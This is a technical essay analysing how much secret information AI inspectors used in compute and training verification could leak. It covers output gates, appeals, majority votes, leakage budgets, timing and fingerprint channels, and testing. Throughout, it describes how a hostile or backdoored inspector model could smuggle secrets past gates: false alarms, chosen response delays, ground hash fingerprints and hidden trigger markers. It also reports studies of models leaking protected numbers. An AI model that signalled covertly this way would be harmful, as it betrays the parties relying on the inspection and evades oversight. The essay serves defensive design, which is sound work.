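In an online discussion of the auditor, one commenter pointed out how a model that only one side trusts could be used against the other. Suppose the rival supplies the model and wants to know whether the developer uses a certain training method. The model reports a false violation if the developer uses that method and answers honestly otherwise. The developer appeals and wins, but the rival has learned that the developer probably uses the method. If the rival initially thought this was 20% likely, and honest mistakes cause false alarms 1% of the time, an overturned alarm raises the probability to 96%.

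The commenter thought this might be acceptable because only a few bits leak even in the worst case. A few bits reveal little of a long cryptographic key, but one bit can fully reveal a yes-or-no secret, and a hostile inspector can choose which secret to reveal. A developer deciding whether to accept a one-bit gate should therefore consider its most valuable yes-or-no secret rather than the value of an average bit in its records.

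Appeals are another possible defence. Under the process that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a developer can correct the detail that set off the alarm and run the check again, or ask a second question whose answer clears the alarm. Both happen inside the protected hardware. An appeal corrects the verdict, but it also helps the rival decode the signal. The rival can now tell whether a violation or the training method caused the alarm, because there are three possible outcomes (True, an alarm that is upheld and an alarm that is overturned), which can carry 1.6 bits.

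The appeals process also has a larger leak. A language model inside the hardware writes a summary of a few words for each successful appeal, such as "Corrected a misspelled name," and a public ledger records it. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry 53 bits. The ledger needs its own gate, with a short list of permitted summaries.

Appeals are better at catching an inspector that signals repeatedly. If an honest inspector wrongly accuses 1% of compliant developers, and its mistakes are independent, ten or more overturned alarms in 100 inspections would happen by chance about once in 13 million. A signalling inspector would be detected well before its tenth overturned alarm, but its first messages would already have arrived.

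The inspector could also avoid raising alarms and signal by choosing between True and Unsure in debatable cases. A developer has no reason to appeal a verdict of True. Some innocent developers also cannot prove their innocence. It is hard to see what evidence would show that a developer has no secret training run at another site, though Rinberg and colleagues argue that a false alarm always implies that exonerating evidence exists somewhere. They treat proving that nothing else is going on as a separate problem, for which they would send in a human evaluator with access to the whole system.

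### Majority votes

The same commenter suggested using five models from five companies in five countries, with a gate that releases only the majority verdict. Three of the models would then have to collude to be sure of getting a message out.

Suppose four of the models are honest and vote independently, and the fifth votes "violation" whenever the developer uses the method. Its vote matters only if the other four split evenly. If each honest model votes "violation" with probability p, whether or not the developer uses the method, the chance of an even split is

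d = 6p²(1 − p)²

The largest entries in the two columns of the resulting table add up to 1 + d, so the verdict reveals at most log₂(1 + d) bits about the method.

| Chance that an honest model votes "violation" | Chance that the fifth vote decides | Most the verdict reveals about the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.0008 bits |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.02 bits |
| 20% | 15% | 0.21 bits |
| 50% | 37.5% | 0.46 bits |

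Voting works very well on clear cases but much less well on debatable ones. If the rival is allowed to choose the questions, it can look for ones that honest models disagree on. A signed plan that fixes the questions in advance would make this harder.

Voting also makes the verdict more accurate. If each model is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time, or 94.8% if one of the five always votes wrongly. Models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes. Shared mistakes would make even splits rarer, which helps secrecy, but wrong majorities more common.

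The small figures in the table depend on how four of the models behave, which the parties cannot verify any better than they could for a single model. Three or more of the five might be working together, so the guaranteed limit for opaque inspectors is still 1 bit. That limit holds only if the gate releases nothing except the winning verdict. If it published how each model voted, there would be 32 possible outputs and the limit would be 5 bits.

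## Adding up leakage over many queries and unlisted outputs

A gate with four verdicts limits each answer to 2 bits, so 40 answers can reveal at most 80 bits. This limit holds even if the rival chooses each question after seeing the earlier verdicts and the inspector remembers everything it was asked. But it must count everything the rival can observe, which is usually more than the wording of the verdicts.

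### Why the limits add

Suppose the rival may ask k questions and the gate allows m verdicts. Fix the rival's strategy, which is its rule for choosing the next question from the verdicts so far. The verdicts then determine the questions, so the rival sees one of at most mᵏ transcripts. Min-capacity never exceeds the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so for the whole session it is at most

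log₂ mᵏ = k log₂ m

By Mestel's result on interactive systems, choosing the questions at random does not raise this limit.

Adding up the measured leakage of separate answers can understate the total. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of a system that first outputs a random bit and then outputs whether that bit differs from a secret bit. Each output alone is a fair coin toss whatever the secret is, so each has zero leakage and zero capacity, but together they reveal the secret. An engineer who tested the answers one at a time would certify 0 bits, while counting the possible transcripts gives a limit of 2 bits, which is too high but safe. Adding capacities is safe if the answers are independent given the secret, but nobody can check that for an opaque inspector.

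Follow-up questions can make a rival much more efficient. In an example from Boreale and Pampaloni, one of N envelopes contains a secret bit and all the others contain the number of that envelope. A rival that reads one envelope before choosing the next needs to open at most two, while one that must choose them all in advance may need to open N − 1. But a developer that insists on seeing all the questions beforehand isn't necessarily safe. Forty questions that each ask for a different part of a key need no follow-ups, and the limit on their answers is still 80 bits.

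A short menu of permitted questions helps more. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that if the system is deterministic, no strategy reveals more than asking every question on the menu once. A gate can impose the same limit on any inspector by storing the inspector's first answer to each question and repeating it whenever the question is asked again. With a menu of 12 questions and four possible verdicts, the rival can then learn at most 24 bits, however often it returns. But stored answers go out of date when the developer's records change.

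### Sessions that end early

The inspector in Rowstron's system can break off a session with an error, for example if a file no longer matches the fingerprint that the developer gave at the start. A hostile inspector could break off whenever it liked, and the rival would see where it stopped. Since i verdicts can form 4ⁱ different strings, the number of possible transcripts is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁴⁰ ≈ (4/3) × 4⁴⁰

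The extra factor of 4/3 raises the limit from 80 bits to about 80.4. With only two verdicts, the factor is 2, which adds one bit per session. Detailed error messages raise the limit more, to 82.1 bits for 40 four-way questions if the inspector can give any of ten reasons for stopping.

Mestel considers a simpler case in which every failed run produces the same error and nothing else. This adds at most one output to the list of possible outputs, a difference Mestel calls trivial. Agentic Witnessing could achieve this by holding back all verdicts until the session ends and releasing only the word "error" if the session fails, but the rival could then no longer ask follow-up questions based on earlier verdicts.

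### A budget for the life of the secret

Rowstron argues that a limit of about 80 bits per session makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit key. This is right for one session. After three sessions, up to 240 bits may have leaked, and the rival's chance of guessing the key is at most one in 65,536. After four sessions, the limit totals 320 bits, which exceeds the key's length, so the certificate no longer protects the key.

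Wiping the inspector's memory between sessions does not prevent this, because the rival remembers which parts of the key it already has and can use its next question to tell the inspector where to resume. Rowstron's cap applies to the questions in one session or time window, so weekly sessions would allow 4,160 bits a year.

The budget therefore has to cover the whole period in which the secret is worth stealing. For an encryption key, that period can end when the developer replaces it, provided nobody has already copied files encrypted with the old one. A training method may stay valuable for years. A developer that wanted to keep the chance of guessing a 256-bit key at or below 2⁻¹²⁸ could let 128 bits leak in total. That allows 64 questions with four possible answers each, or one question with two possible answers every month for more than ten years.

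Someone also has to keep a running total of the leakage. An inspector that retains nothing cannot do this, but the developer issues a signed ticket for each session, and both sides could keep copies. The total must include every asker that might share its answers, so it is safer to set a budget for each secret than for each asker. Five states with budgets of 80 bits each can pool 400 bits, and a single state could ask through several companies.

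*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which AI agents create other agents and lend them part of their own budget. A machine-checked proof shows that a tree of agents cannot spend more than the budget at its root, but the proof covers only one batch of loans. The system is a partial precedent for a leakage account, which could lend questions to several askers in the same way.

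### Capping the number of alarms

A thousand binary verdicts can carry 1,000 bits. If compliance is the rule, though, nearly all of them should read "no violation", and the gate can insist on this by stopping the process at the fifth alarm. The rival then sees a string of verdicts with at most five alarms in it. The number of such strings is

C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 5) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹²

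where C(1000, j) is the number of ways to place j alarms among 1,000 verdicts. The logarithm is 42.9 bits. Each alarm contributes about 10 bits, because it can fall in any of 1,000 places, and the total is then about 7 bits lower because the alarms are interchangeable.

This count comes from statistics. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) deals with analysts who test one idea after another on the same reserved data and gradually fit their ideas to that data's quirks. Its SparseValidate algorithm limits the total number of queries and sets a smaller limit on queries that return 1. The proof that the data stay reliable relies on counting binary strings with few ones.

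The gate enforces the cap, so this limit holds at any alarm rate, while the Shannon figure for rare alarms depends on an assumed rate. But honest mistakes also count toward the cap. The table assumes that every developer complies and that the inspector's mistakes are independent.

| Process stops at | Limit for 1,000 verdicts | Chance of stopping if 0.1% of verdicts are false alarms | Chance if 1% are |
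|---|---|---|---|
| 1st alarm | 10.0 bits | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5th alarm | 42.9 bits | 0.4% | 97% |
| 20th alarm | 138 bits | almost 0% | 0.3% |

An inspector that wrongly accuses one compliant developer in a hundred would almost always hit a cap of five before the thousandth verdict. The parties would need either a better inspector or a cap of about 20, which would more than triple the limit on leakage. If the parties reset the counter after the process stops, another 42.9 bits can leak.

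### Asking the same question again

A noisy inspector may answer the same question differently each time, so a rival can learn more by repeating the question. Suppose the inspector keeps no memory, uses fresh randomness each time, and answers one binary question n times about the same records. For any given set of records, each answer is True with the same probability, so the rival learns only from the number of Trues, not their order. That number has n + 1 possible values, so the leakage is at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

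For 1,000 repetitions, this gives a limit of just under 10 bits instead of 1,000. The column formula lowers the limit to about 5.3 bits, because neighbouring totals are hard to tell apart. With four verdicts and 40 repetitions, there are 12,341 possible tallies, and the limit is 13.6 bits instead of 80.

Attackers try to learn a cryptographic device's key by timing the device over and over. In *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, Köpf and Smith (2010) prove limits on the min-entropy leakage of such attacks when the device uses blinding, which disguises each input with fresh randomness.

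Unlike the plain count of transcripts, this limit depends on how the inspector behaves. The parties can enforce part of that behavior from outside by restarting the inspector from an identical copy before each answer. They must also keep from it anything that reveals how many times it has already answered. Otherwise, it could send the first bit of a key on the first repetition, the second bit on the second, and so on. Agentic Witnessing doesn't meet this condition, because the rival sends a running question number with each question. A hostile inspector could also use a clock or small changes in the question's wording to tell repetitions apart.

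### How far the count can overshoot

A limit that holds for every inspector can be far above what a particular system leaks. Kawamoto and colleagues analyze a system with three possible secrets and three outputs, run ten times on the same secret. The observer assigns the secrets prior probabilities of 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50.

| Method | Bits for ten runs |
|---|---|
| Exact min-entropy leakage | 0.1319 |
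| Improved bound of Kawamoto and colleagues | 0.7444 |
| Ten times the min-capacity of one run | 4.114 |
| Counting the outputs (3¹⁰) | 15.8 |

The capacity bound is about 31 times the true value. It is also useless for this observer, who starts with an even chance of guessing the secret and so cannot gain more than 1 bit.

The improved bound multiplies the leakage of a single run under the actual prior by ten, which gives 0.45 bits. It then corrects for the shared secret by an amount that depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest prior probabilities. With the 1% secret included, the correction alone would be about 51 bits. Kawamoto and colleagues therefore exclude that secret, which reduces the correction to 0.26 bits, and add 0.03 bits to cover the resulting error.

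The exact value and the improved bound require both the channel table and the prior, while the capacity bound requires only the table. The parties to an inspection by an opaque model have neither, so they can either accept the 15.8-bit bound or lower it with a gate that allows fewer transcripts.

It is easier to settle whether a gate will keep the total low over a long period, because a gate is a small machine with a known design. Mestel studies deterministic finite-state machines that two people use at once, one of whom tries to signal to the other. The capacity over n steps grows either in proportion to n or no faster than a multiple of log n, and a fast algorithm can determine which. A machine that relays messages, for example, can carry n bits in n steps. Mestel's other example is a scheduler for a shared resource, which lets the sender take priority once and give it up once. The sender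 can choose those two moments in about n²/2 ways, so 1,000 steps carry about 19 bits.

This applies to an inspection if we treat the inspector as the sender and the gate as the machine. An ordinary one-bit gate is a relay. If the gate stops at the fifth alarm, the maximum leakage grows logarithmically with the number of verdicts. A thousand verdicts can carry 42.9 bits, and a million can carry only 93. If the gate's alarm counter resets every thousand verdicts, the maximum leakage grows linearly again.

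Mestel suggests treating linear growth in leakage as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe, because logarithmic growth doesn't speed up an exhaustive search for a key very much, but concedes that this won't suit every situation. For example, it doesn't suit a developer whose secret is a yes-or-no fact, because a single alarm can reveal it.

### Response times

All these totals are for a rival that sees only the verdicts. If it can also distinguish 60 response times, each answer has 4 × 60 = 240 possible values instead of 4, which adds 5.9 bits per question. The limit for 40 questions then rises from 80 bits to about 316, enough to carry a 256-bit key in one session.

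Sixty possible response times is a realistic number. In Rowstron's audit of the system's own code, six simple questions took between 16 and 126 seconds each, and the language model accounted for 80% to 97% of that time. A hostile model could easily delay its answer by reading a few more files. When the model runs remotely, the irregular delays of an internet connection blur small, accidental differences in timing, and Rowstron calls them a natural defence. But an inspector that signals deliberately can choose delays far longer than the network's, for example by answering after any whole number of minutes up to an hour.

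Rowstron's fixed delay would remove this channel but slow the answers down. A gate could instead release answers at 5 or 20 minutes, whichever comes first after the inspector finishes. Each answer would then have eight possible values, and the limit for 40 questions would be 120 bits. With either method, the gate needs a deadline after which it returns Error even if the inspector hasn't finished, because otherwise the number of possible response times has no limit.

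### Logs, fingerprints and signatures

The length of the encrypted log could carry another 16 bits, which raises the limit for a session from 316 bits to about 332. The log includes the full exchange with the developer's files, so its length depends on how much the model read as well as how much it wrote. Padding every log to the same size would remove these 16 bits, while rounding the length up to one of 16 sizes would leave 4 of them.

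The signed certificate that comes with each verdict needs more care because it depends on a fingerprint of all the requests and replies so far. If the rival receives that fingerprint in order to check the signatures, a hostile inspector could use it to send a message. The inspector would calculate the fingerprints that different harmless-looking file searches would produce, then make the search whose fingerprint begins with the bits it wanted to send. Choosing 20 bits for each question takes about a million trials, which a computer can do in seconds, and could carry 800 bits over 40 questions. A language model could not do the arithmetic unaided, but might if it could run code.

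The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret random number of its own into the fingerprint before the rival sees it. The inspector can then no longer predict the result, and the developer can still prove later what the fingerprint was.

The signature can also leak information. Many signature methods leave the signer some freedom, which can be used to hide a message, as the history of the Minuteman scheme showed. The model should therefore never produce the signature. In Rowstron's design, ordinary published code produces it, and that code is part of what the developer has to check.

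### Deliberate faults

A gate works only if both sides trust it, and rival states may not trust any chip that the other could have altered. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Devices on the data centre's network cables send the rival only fingerprints of the traffic. The rival picks some of these at random, and the developer must then load the matching data onto computers in an isolated room. There, at least three separate machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the work and check it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the machines agree.

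This gives the developer more than a count of outputs, because its own machine has calculated the same result, so the rival's machine cannot replace that result with a message. Cankaya also has the developer's equipment convert the outgoing light signal to an electrical one and send it out again as new light, in batches or at random times. This removes messages hidden in the timing or shape of the signal. The rival gets a copy of what was sent on, so it can check that nobody changed the result. The network devices don't attach timestamps to their fingerprints, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a message.

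The rival's machine can still disagree on purpose. The machines then release nothing, and the rival learns one bit from whether a result appeared. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults, and to investigate if faults exceed it. The rate cannot be zero, because real hardware also fails by accident.

One bit per fault is correct when the machines check a single item, but over many items the rival also learns which one failed. One fault among 1,000 checks can carry about 10 bits, and five can carry 42.9, the same as five alarms. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of workloads a day, and five faults among a million checks can carry 93 bits. A fault budget should therefore include the number of checks as well as the number of faults. Releasing results in batches of 1,000, and withholding the whole batch if there is any disagreement,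 would reduce the limit to 1 bit per batch, but one accidental fault would then delay 1,000 results.

Cross-checking also protects against dishonest machines better than against a dishonest model. If all three machines run the same AI model and someone has trained it to signal, they will all produce the same signal and release it. If each side brings its own model, honest models will sometimes disagree on debatable cases, and those disagreements will use up the fault budget. The number of possible results therefore still matters. Cankaya suggests that a report of a violation could point to the fingerprints of the suspicious data. If the rival has challenged 1,000 fingerprints and the report may name any subset of them, a signalling model could send 1,000 bits.

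Cankaya published the design as a draft to attract criticism, and it leaves open how an investigation would tell an accident from an attack. The design is stricter about small leaks than Agentic Witnessing, which has an 80-bit budget. Cankaya warns that even single-digit numbers of bits can be consequential, because the machines in the room, some of which the rival controls, work directly on model weights, training data and customers' data. The room might need only three racks of computers, so extreme caution is more practical there than across a whole data centre.

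## Analysing and testing the inspector itself

Counting outputs gives a leakage limit that holds for every inspector, but a particular inspector may leak much less. Suppose a rival asks ten questions, each about whether the developer's largest run was above a certain size. Ten True-or-False verdicts can form 1,024 transcripts, so the limit is 10 bits. But consistent answers can only place the size in one of 11 ranges, so an honest inspector leaks at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The parties could certify the lower figure if they could establish from the inspector's code or behaviour that it answers consistently.

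A single verdict leaves less to gain, because a deterministic inspector that can return both True and False already reaches the 1-bit limit.

### Counting classes from the code

A deterministic program sorts secrets into classes that produce the same output, and its min-capacity is the logarithm of the number of classes. A software tool can find these classes from the code. Take a five-line program that describes a training run with three binary flags:

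```
s = size of the largest run, a whole number from 0 to 255
a = 1 if s > 200, otherwise 0
b = 1 if s > 100, otherwise 0
c = 1 if s > 200 and s is even, otherwise 0
print a, b, c
```

Three flags have eight combinations, so the output can reveal at most 3 bits. The tool starts with all 256 sizes in one class. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting logical conditions, to find two sizes in the same class that produce different flags. The solver might return 50 and 150. The tool splits the class to separate them and repeats the search until the solver proves that no such pair is left. Another algorithm then counts the sizes in each class.

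| Flags printed | Sizes in the class | Number of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 to 100 | 101 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 101 to 200 | 100 |
| 1, 1, 0 | odd sizes from 201 to 255 | 28 |
| 1, 1, 1 | even sizes from 202 to 254 | 27 |

There are four classes, so the min-capacity is 2 bits instead of 3. If all sizes are equally likely, the Shannon leakage is 1.75 bits. The table also shows that the third flag reveals whether a run above 200 had an even size, which is irrelevant to every rule. Yasuoka and Terauchi credit Backes and colleagues, and also Heusser and Malacaria, with exact methods that combine counting with comparisons between runs.

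A tool that only has to check a stated limit can avoid the counting. To check a limit of q bits, it makes 2^q + 1 copies of the program, rounded down, gives each copy its own secret, and tries to prove that at least two copies print the same thing whatever the secrets are. Five copies are enough to confirm the 2-bit limit in the example, because there are only four classes and so two of any five sizes must share one. But a 20-bit limit takes 1,048,577 copies. Yasuoka and Terauchi doubt that the approach will lead to practical checking, though they mention some promising early results.

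### How hard an exact bound is

Yasuoka and Terauchi study what they call the bounding problem, which is to decide whether a given program leaks at most q bits. They consider deterministic programs that always finish, and they cover several measures of leakage. One measure is guessing entropy, the average number of guesses an attacker needs. For that measure, q limits the number of guesses saved rather than the number of bits.

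| Property to check | Runs that are enough to refute it, for a fixed q | Difficulty for loop-free Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | 2 | coNP-complete |
| Capacity at most q | ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 | PP-hard |
| Min-entropy leakage at most q, uniform prior | ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 without public inputs, otherwise no fixed number | PP-hard |
| Fall in guessing entropy at most q, uniform prior | a number that depends on q without public inputs, otherwise no fixed number | PP-hard |
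| Shannon leakage at most q, uniform prior | no fixed number | PP-hard |

A public input is one that the receiving party can see or choose, such as its question. A bound on Shannon leakage is the hardest to refute from a few runs because Shannon leakage is an average. Whatever those runs output, the program might print the same word for nearly all other secrets and so leak almost nothing on average.

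The last column concerns programs with only true-or-false variables, assignments and "if" statements, with q given as part of the problem. For a problem in coNP, a short counterexample can prove that the answer is "no". For noninterference, the counterexample is a pair of secrets that produce different outputs. PP includes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for more than half of all possible inputs, and a PP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in PP. PP contains both NP and coNP, and computer scientists believe it is strictly larger than either.

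A simple program shows why bounding leakage involves this kind of counting. The program prints its secret if the secret satisfies a certain formula, and otherwise prints a fixed word. It therefore has one possible output for each input that satisfies the formula, plus the fixed word. A quick way to check limits on this program's capacity would also be a quick way to tell whether more than half of the inputs satisfy the formula.

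An earlier paper, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, studies how hard it is to compare the leakage of two programs. Deciding which one leaks more under a uniform prior is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the inputs that satisfy a formula. Deciding whether one leaks no more than the other under every prior is easier. It is coNP-complete, like noninterference, because it reduces to Malacaria's comparison of the two programs' classes. An engineer could therefore compare an inspector with a simple reference program whose leakage is known.

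### A neural network as a program

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works on every program, unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turn out to be easy. A particular program can still be quick to analyse. The five-line example was easy, and an output gate should be too if its designers keep it simple.

A language model with fixed weights, fixed random numbers and a maximum length for inputs and answers is equivalent to a very large loop-free Boolean program, because it does a finite amount of arithmetic on finite-precision numbers. Small networks can compute any logical formula, so a general method for bounding the leakage of networks would have to solve the PP-hard cases as well.

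Size is a problem even if a particular network is not one of the hard cases. A typical model with 8 billion weights does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads. If one multiplication takes about a thousand logic gates, one token corresponds to 8 trillion gates, and a million tokens of training records to about 8 × 10¹⁸. To confirm the 3.5-bit limit for the ten questions about run size, a solver would have to reason about 12 copies of this circuit, each answering all ten questions.

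Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that runs language models on private data inside protected hardware. They note that frameworks exist for proving bounds on generative models, but say the bounds remain underexplored and do not scale to large models. Their own evidence about leakage comes from tests.

### Estimating leakage from repeated runs

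Testing treats the inspector as a black box. *LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) presents a tool that runs a Java program many times and counts how often each secret occurs with each output. An analyst first marks which values are secret and which an outsider can see. The tool estimates probabilities from these counts and calculates the Shannon and min-entropy leakage, with confidence intervals.

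Chothia and colleagues' best example is a protocol that lets four diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning which one. The contents of the messages reveal nothing about who paid, but after 2,600 runs the tool estimated a Shannon leakage of about 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. The payer also had to send payment details to the waiter and so tended to announce a result later than the others, which meant that the order of the messages revealed information about who had paid. When every diner was made to wait 100 milliseconds before announcing, the tool found no sign of a leak in 5,700 runs.

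Sampling error can make a system that leaks nothing appear to leak, because chance alone makes some outputs more common with some secrets. With ten secrets, four outputs and 200 runs, the apparent leak averages about 0.1 bits. LeakWatch corrects for this, but it needs at least four runs for every combination of secret and output, and usually many more for min-entropy leakage. For a secret with 2²⁰ possible values and an inspector with four verdicts, the minimum is 16.8 million runs, which would take one machine 32 years at a minute per run.

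The runs also have to be independent. LeakWatch loads a fresh copy of the program's code before each run so that nothing carries over, and testers would have to restart an AI inspector in the same way.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, use machine learning to reduce the number of runs needed. They train a classifier to guess the secret from the output and use its error rate to estimate the lowest error rate any guesser could achieve, which determines the min-entropy leakage. Their nearest-neighbour classifiers guess the secret that produced the most similar outputs in the training data. This works well for outputs such as response times, because two nearly equal times often have the same cause. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, plain counting needed 35,016 examples to reach an accurate estimate, and the nearest-neighbour method needed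 333. In a system with randomly chosen probabilities, both needed 10,070. In another, built to mislead the nearest-neighbour method, that method needed 29,863 and counting needed 22,908.

### Why no estimator can certify an unknown system

Cherubin and colleagues explain this pattern with the "no free lunch" theorem of machine learning. Averaged over all possible systems, every learning method, including random guessing, does equally well on outputs that were not in its training data. An estimator that does better on some systems must therefore do worse on others. Their estimators all converge to the right answer as the number of examples grows, but no estimator can guarantee its accuracy after a fixed number of examples without assumptions about the system. They recommend running several and using whichever converges fastest.

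When an inspector has only four verdicts, testers will soon have seen them all. The main difficulty is that they will never have tried more than a tiny fraction of the possible records. For deterministic programs, Boreale and Paolini (2014) prove in *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation* that, without substantial prior knowledge of how the outputs are distributed, no black-box estimator does significantly better than trying every input. Trying every 64-bit input would take 585 years at a billion runs per second.

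A certificate needs upper bounds, which are difficult to establish by testing. If a tester has seen 50 different transcripts, the inspector can produce at least 50, but an untried set of records might still produce another. Boreale and Paolini can obtain lower bounds that hold with high probability under any input distribution if they have some control over the inputs. Their estimator gives tight upper bounds only if the outputs are close to equally likely.

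### A clean record of 3,000 tests

Suppose testers run the inspector on 3,000 sets of records and find no leaks. If it leaked on a fraction p of such sets, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no leaks.

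The 0.1% figure applies only to records like those tested. It also assumes that the testers can recognise a leak, which they could not do if the inspector signalled by choosing between True and Unsure in debatable cases.

Even a correct leak rate doesn't put an upper bound on the capacity. Because the rate is an average, it is also little help to a developer whose records are among the few that trigger the leak.

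An inspector can leak secrets and still pass any realistic number of random tests. Suppose the model answers honestly unless its input contains a particular 64-bit marker, in which case its verdicts spell out a key. A random input contains the marker with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so a billion tests would have a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of finding it. The rival knows the marker and can put it in a question. It can be hidden in ordinary wording, because a choice between two synonyms encodes one bit and a long question has room for 64 such choices.

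| Length of the marker | Chance that 3,000 tests include it | Chance that a billion tests include it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 95% | almost 100% |
| 20 bits | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 40 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.09% |
| 64 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If the parties fix the wording of every question before they choose the model, the rival can no longer send a marker this way. But the trigger could instead be something in the developer's own files, such as an unusual combination of training settings. Fixing the wording doesn't help testers find that trigger if they don't know which combination to try.

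### Secrets in a model's ordinary answers

Testers can also look for the wrong kind of leak. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models, since superseded, to keep a number secret while doing unrelated tasks. When asked directly for the number, the models never revealed it in 160 attempts. By the arithmetic above, this supports a disclosure rate below about 2%.

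They then trained small language models as decoders to guess the secret from harmless answers, such as lists of numbers. For each tested model and secret length, they drew 1,000 random secrets, collected ten responses to each prompt for each secret, and held back a tenth of the data for testing. The decoders recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered four-digit secrets 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage at four digits or more.

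Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak the number by avoiding it. If a model never includes 47 in its lists of random two-digit numbers, a reader of enough lists can work out which number is missing. In support of this, the decoders could not recover other numbers of the same length that were in the same context but that the models had not been told to protect. More forceful instructions could increase the leak. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5% of digits right after a terse instruction to keep the secret and 64% after a long, emphatic policy.

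These are the best results from 18 prompt templates and several decoders. The length of the secret has to be known in advance, and open-ended prompts leaked almost nothing. The two-digit result is also less impressive than it sounds, because there are only 100 two-digit secrets and all of them were almost certainly in the decoder's training data. At four digits, most of the test secrets were not in that data.

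In a further experiment, Fairoze and colleagues used personal facts instead of digits. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random subsets of 15 facts about one user, such as health conditions, and tried to tell from its routine writing which facts it had been given. A trained classifier's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 32 percentage points. The difference was 6 points for a language model that looked for explicit mentions. A test that relies on a reader to spot disclosures can therefore miss most of what a trained classifier finds.

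An output gate would block the lists and the prose, and its limit already covers any remaining correlation between the secret and the verdicts.

### Bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure leakage one answer at a time. Let Z be everything an observer sees after one query, and let T be the property the observer wants to learn or bring about. They call the mutual information I(Z;T) the number of bits leaked per query. In their experiments on seven models, T was usually whether an attempt had succeeded, such as an attempt to extract a hidden system prompt, so the bits do not measure how much of the prompt leaked.

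They compared this quantity with N, the number of queries needed for success, while varying what the observer could see. With the answer text alone, N was about a thousand. It fell to about a hundred when the observer could also see the model's token probabilities, and to a few dozen when the observer could see the model's written reasoning. On a graph of log N against log I, the fitted slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for observers that adapted each query to earlier answers. A slope of −1 means that N is proportional to 1/I, so doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. This relationship did not hold for observers that didn't adapt, whose slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

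Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem that reaching an error rate of ε takes at least log₂(1/ε)/I(Z;T) queries. This fails in simple cases. If T is a fair coin toss and one answer reveals it, the leakage is 1 bit and a single query leaves no error, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand. They measured the inverse relationship in these models, but it therefore does not guarantee a minimum number of queries.

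It would also be risky to use their estimates to set a limit on queries. They estimate I(Z;T) with three neural-network methods, each meant to give a lower bound, and take the largest result. If the true leakage is higher, a rival needs fewer queries than the estimate suggests.

### Tests of a protected model

Duddu and He tested defences for models that answer in free text. They trained each model to resist revealing marked items, such as names and places. A second model then checked every answer and rewrote any that revealed a marked item. They applied this to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, using 100 test cases per task.

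The undefended models disclosed marked items, literally or in paraphrase, in 59% to 100% of their answers to adversarial queries about a private document. With both defences, the figure was 1% to 3%. For indirect queries, which asked the model to describe or spell out an item, disclosure fell from 49–66% to 2–5%. Used alone, the training sometimes increased disclosure. In a task that involved searching a private database, it raised one model's disclosure rate on indirect queries from 67% to 89%, and adding the checking model lowered the rate to 5%.

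Even zero disclosures in 100 independent cases would support only a rate below about 3%. Duddu and He note that they counted only items an automatic detector had marked as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher. The language model that judged whether an answer disclosed something was a separate copy of the model that did the checking, so a paraphrase that got past the checker would probably get past the judge too. Neither was trained to find statistical traces like those Fairoze and colleagues exploited.

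One of Duddu and He's defences depends much less on tests. If the system fetches only the records most relevant to a query, an observer who sees which records it reads can pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. Duddu and He instead have the model read every record in the same order for every query. The order then carries no information about the query, and the observer's success rate fell to 5%, the level of random guessing. However, the work needed for each query grows in proportion to the size of the database.

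### Refuting a claimed bound

A test can disprove a claimed limit on leakage. The claim that a deterministic inspector leaks at most 1 bit is false if three sets of records get three different verdicts on the same question. A trained decoder can also disprove a limit claimed for free text. The decoder that recovered 82% of four-digit secrets raised the chance of a correct guess from 0.0001 to 0.82, a min-entropy leakage of 13.0 bits out of a possible 13.3. The test set contained only about 100 secrets, but even a 73% success rate would mean a leakage of 12.8 bits. An inspected party that hires people to build such decoders can reject a bad inspector before it reads any real records.

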